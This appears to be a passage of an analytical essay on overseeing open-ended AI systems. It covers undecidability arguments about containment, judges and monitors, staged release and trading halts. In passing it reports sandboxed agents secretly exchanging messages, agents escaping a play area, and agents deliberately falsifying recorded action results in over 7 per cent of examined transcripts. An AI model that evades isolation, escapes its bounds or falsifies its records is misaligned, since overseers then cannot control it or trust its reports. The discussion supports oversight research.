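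Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether people can steer an open-ended process. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The outcomes differed possibly because the fox breeders could inspect every generation and decide which animals would reproduce, whereas nobody could do this with the toads once they had spread. If so, control may depend less on foreseeing the outcome than on keeping the ability to select and remove agents. Three cases are too few to establish this, and Ecoffet and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them.

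Researchers have proposed experiments on predicting and controlling open-ended systems. One would run a system for a while, split it into copies that receive different random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge. Another would train a controller to choose incentives that lead to a specified result. A third would require a search to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because the search must recognise a dangerous behaviour before trying it.

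Overseers must understand artefacts to select and remove them. Hughes and colleagues argue that as artefacts become more complex, people may lose the ability to give informed guidance. Under their learnability condition, the system would then no longer be open-ended for those people. Hughes and colleagues therefore regard understanding as a requirement for usefulness as well as safety. They suggest building systems designed to teach their observers and to point out unexpected artefacts that may be important. They also hope that AI can automate much of the interpretation of what a system has produced.

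The learnability condition is too weak to guarantee good oversight, though, because it concerns only how accurate predictions are on average. An overseer could keep getting better at predicting a system's ordinary products and still fail to recognise the one in 10,000 that is dangerous.

Hughes and colleagues admit that no one yet knows how to direct a system toward an objective without ending its open-endedness. They also warn that two open-ended systems might interact in a way that stops both from being open-ended, leaving people less able to respond to new challenges. Since some failures may be impossible to foresee, they want safety measures that improve in response to failures.

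Sheth and colleagues go further, claiming that a system can't maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, and that improving any two must make the third worse. They support this with figures for OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public collection grew to over 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. The figures are consistent with a trade-off, but they include no slower or less inventive system for comparison. A badly designed system could also improve in all three respects if its developers fixed a bug that made it slow, repetitive and unsafe. The claim is more plausible for systems that are already well designed, where more checking usually takes more time.

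### What undecidability rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that oversight of a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle because no algorithm can foresee what every program will do. For any Turing machine and any input, one can write a program that runs the machine on that input in isolation and then does something harmful. This program causes harm if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that could identify every harmful program would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

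The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge disputes the conclusion in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, while overseers need to assess particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also notes that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs, although it considers powerful AI systems uncontainable for other reasons.

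CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection and accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling systems. But they think a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. CSER replies that these problems are not arbitrary, so solving them doesn't require being able to run every possible program.

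CSER is right about the theorem. Whether restricted systems could be useful enough is an empirical question outside the theorem's scope. People write many predictable programs in general programming languages, so the language itself is not the obstacle. An agent that constantly writes and runs new code is harder to oversee because its overseers keep facing unfamiliar programs.

The argument also depends on a strict definition of containment, under which a control must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. An overseer may be willing to block some harmless programs too. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) states the general limit that no method of analysis can do three things at once for arbitrary programs: always give an answer, approve only programs that obey a rule, and approve every program that obeys it. A cautious checker can do the first two by rejecting whatever it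 can't verify. It will then reject some safe programs, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) argues that any finite set of rules must leave some safe programs uncertified.

Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice there will always be some error, however small, in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a checker that must classify every program, but a checker that may refuse to approve a program can avoid approving any harmful programs. In a 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they acknowledge that people trust smartphones although nobody has proved the software safe. They doubt that this trust would be justified for a superintelligent machine that keeps learning.

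Testing can't prove that a system is safe, just as running a program can't prove that it will never stop. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies this point to the Hugging Face attack and shows that, under any computable rule for when to stop testing, the tests of infinitely many unsafe programs will end with no violation found.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building systems from parts with proven properties. If a neural network always finishes its calculation and takes inputs of at most L bits, someone could in principle verify it by trying all 2ᴸ inputs, but this is impractical unless L is small. A method that takes less computation is to run a second program, the judge, on every output and replace any output that fails its test with a harmless default. The system's final output then always passes the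 judge's test, but the system runs more slowly and sometimes gives a useless answer. Writing a judge that detects harm is still the hardest part.

Running the network in a loop, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent, can break this guarantee. The loop may never end, and approving each output separately doesn't make the whole sequence safe. A judge that approves every payment below £100 would approve a thousand payments of £99. Melo and colleagues therefore propose forcing the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, which limits what it can do over time. They mention 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit, but at a billion steps a second, that would take about 38 million years.

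A rule about total spending needs a counter. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that if rules may use two unlimited counters, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a rule could ever be broken. The paper also describes a restricted but still expressive rule language in which the time to check each action grows only polynomially with the size of the rules and the action.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) claims that no monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a rule. A monitor can still check some actions that an agent has proposed but not yet carried out, which is easier than predicting them. For example, it can easily reject a proposed payment above £100. But if the proposed action is to run a new program, checking its consequences may again be undecidable.

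For agents that modify themselves, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general procedure can determine whether a safety property will survive the next modification. A designer can avoid the question by keeping the evaluator outside the part of the system that changes, so that every new version faces the same check. According to the paper, every such strategy sacrifices freedom to modify the system, fast verification or an exact guarantee. Many overseers would accept that tradeoff, but it means that a system can't be both free to change in any way and certified in advance.

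### Measures that need no forecast

A fixed limit on actions works no matter how agents' strategies develop. An agent with no means of making payments can't spend money, whatever it learns. But it can't make useful payments either, and isolating an agent completely would remove most of the benefits of having it.

Such limits also have to work as intended. The July agents had separate sandboxes and still found a way to exchange messages, and some of the hide-and-seek agents escaped from their play area. As *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out, a monitor can keep a program contained only if every way out passes through it. Limits on individual agents may not restrain a group. If 1,200 agents may each spend £99, together they can spend £118,800, so some limits must apply to the total.

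Monitoring can detect changes that happen after a test, but *Intent-Driven Computing* notes that monitors often observe an effect only after the damage is done. Monitoring also takes a lot of human attention. Suppose a system produces 100,000 artefacts a day, of which ten are harmful, and an automatic monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The monitor will flag about 1,009 artefacts a day, only nine of them harmful, and miss one harmful artefact. Sheth and colleagues suggest layered supervision, in which lightweight monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones.

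The overseer must also be able to trust the records. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts that Greenblatt and his colleagues examined, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded result of an action. All the cases they saw were tests that were easy to notice, and they found no sign that agents had managed to alter the original transcripts.

Monitors that never change may become less effective as agents learn to avoid them. Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that adapt along with the system. This would create another arms race, which could end in disengagement if the overseer missed every violation.

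Staged release starts with a small group of users, which limits the damage a surprise can do. It also delays the benefits for everyone else and may not reveal problems that depend on scale. A thousand agents can form about 500,000 pairs, while 100,000 agents can form about 5 billion. If one pair in 10 million interacts dangerously, a group of a thousand has about a 5 per cent chance of containing such a pair, and a group of 100,000 will contain about 500. Some changes also take a long time to appear. Bacteria, for example, evolved the ability to consume citrate after more than 30,000 generations. Developers therefore need to be able to withdraw a system at later stages too.

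Hughes and colleagues call for ways to prevent feedback loops from reaching tipping points, as they do in the sudden market collapses known as flash crashes. Stock exchanges use automatic halts for this purpose. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. An automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, after which prices stabilised and soon began to recover. The timing suggests the pause helped, although one episode can't prove it.

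A halt can also make matters worse if people anticipate it. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5 per cent fall and ended it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, apparently in part because traders hurried to sell before it was stopped, and regulators then suspended the rule. Learning agents might likewise change their behaviour as they approach a known trigger.

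Markets are also easier to oversee because prices are easy to measure and pausing trading is usually safe. Overseers of AI agents need a similarly clear signal, such as any message between agents that are supposed to be isolated from each other. They also need a safe way to stop the agents, which may be difficult if the agents are running a power grid.

Slowing adaptation gives overseers more time to respond, although the learning is just as chaotic from round to round. In the earlier example of a chaotic system, the forecast lasted about 115 rounds. That is less than two hours if the agents update once a minute, but almost four months if they update once a day. Changing the learning rule can also help, since the models of learning in games suggest that play often settles more easily with shorter memories and fewer players.

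Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much an artefact may differ from the one before it, but small changes can still add up. If each version may be 1 per cent more complex than the last, the hundredth new version can be 2.7 times as complex as the original. Limiting how much every version may differ from an approved original would prevent this drift, but it would also keep the system from ever moving far beyond what people had approved.

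Restricting adaptation can also remove the benefits of co-adaptation. In Avida, hosts became less complex when researchers stopped the parasites from evolving. Hammond and colleagues point out that adaptive agents have a competitive advantage, so a developer who restricts its own agents may lose users to one who doesn't. A shared limit would avoid this, but only if competitors could verify that everyone was following it.
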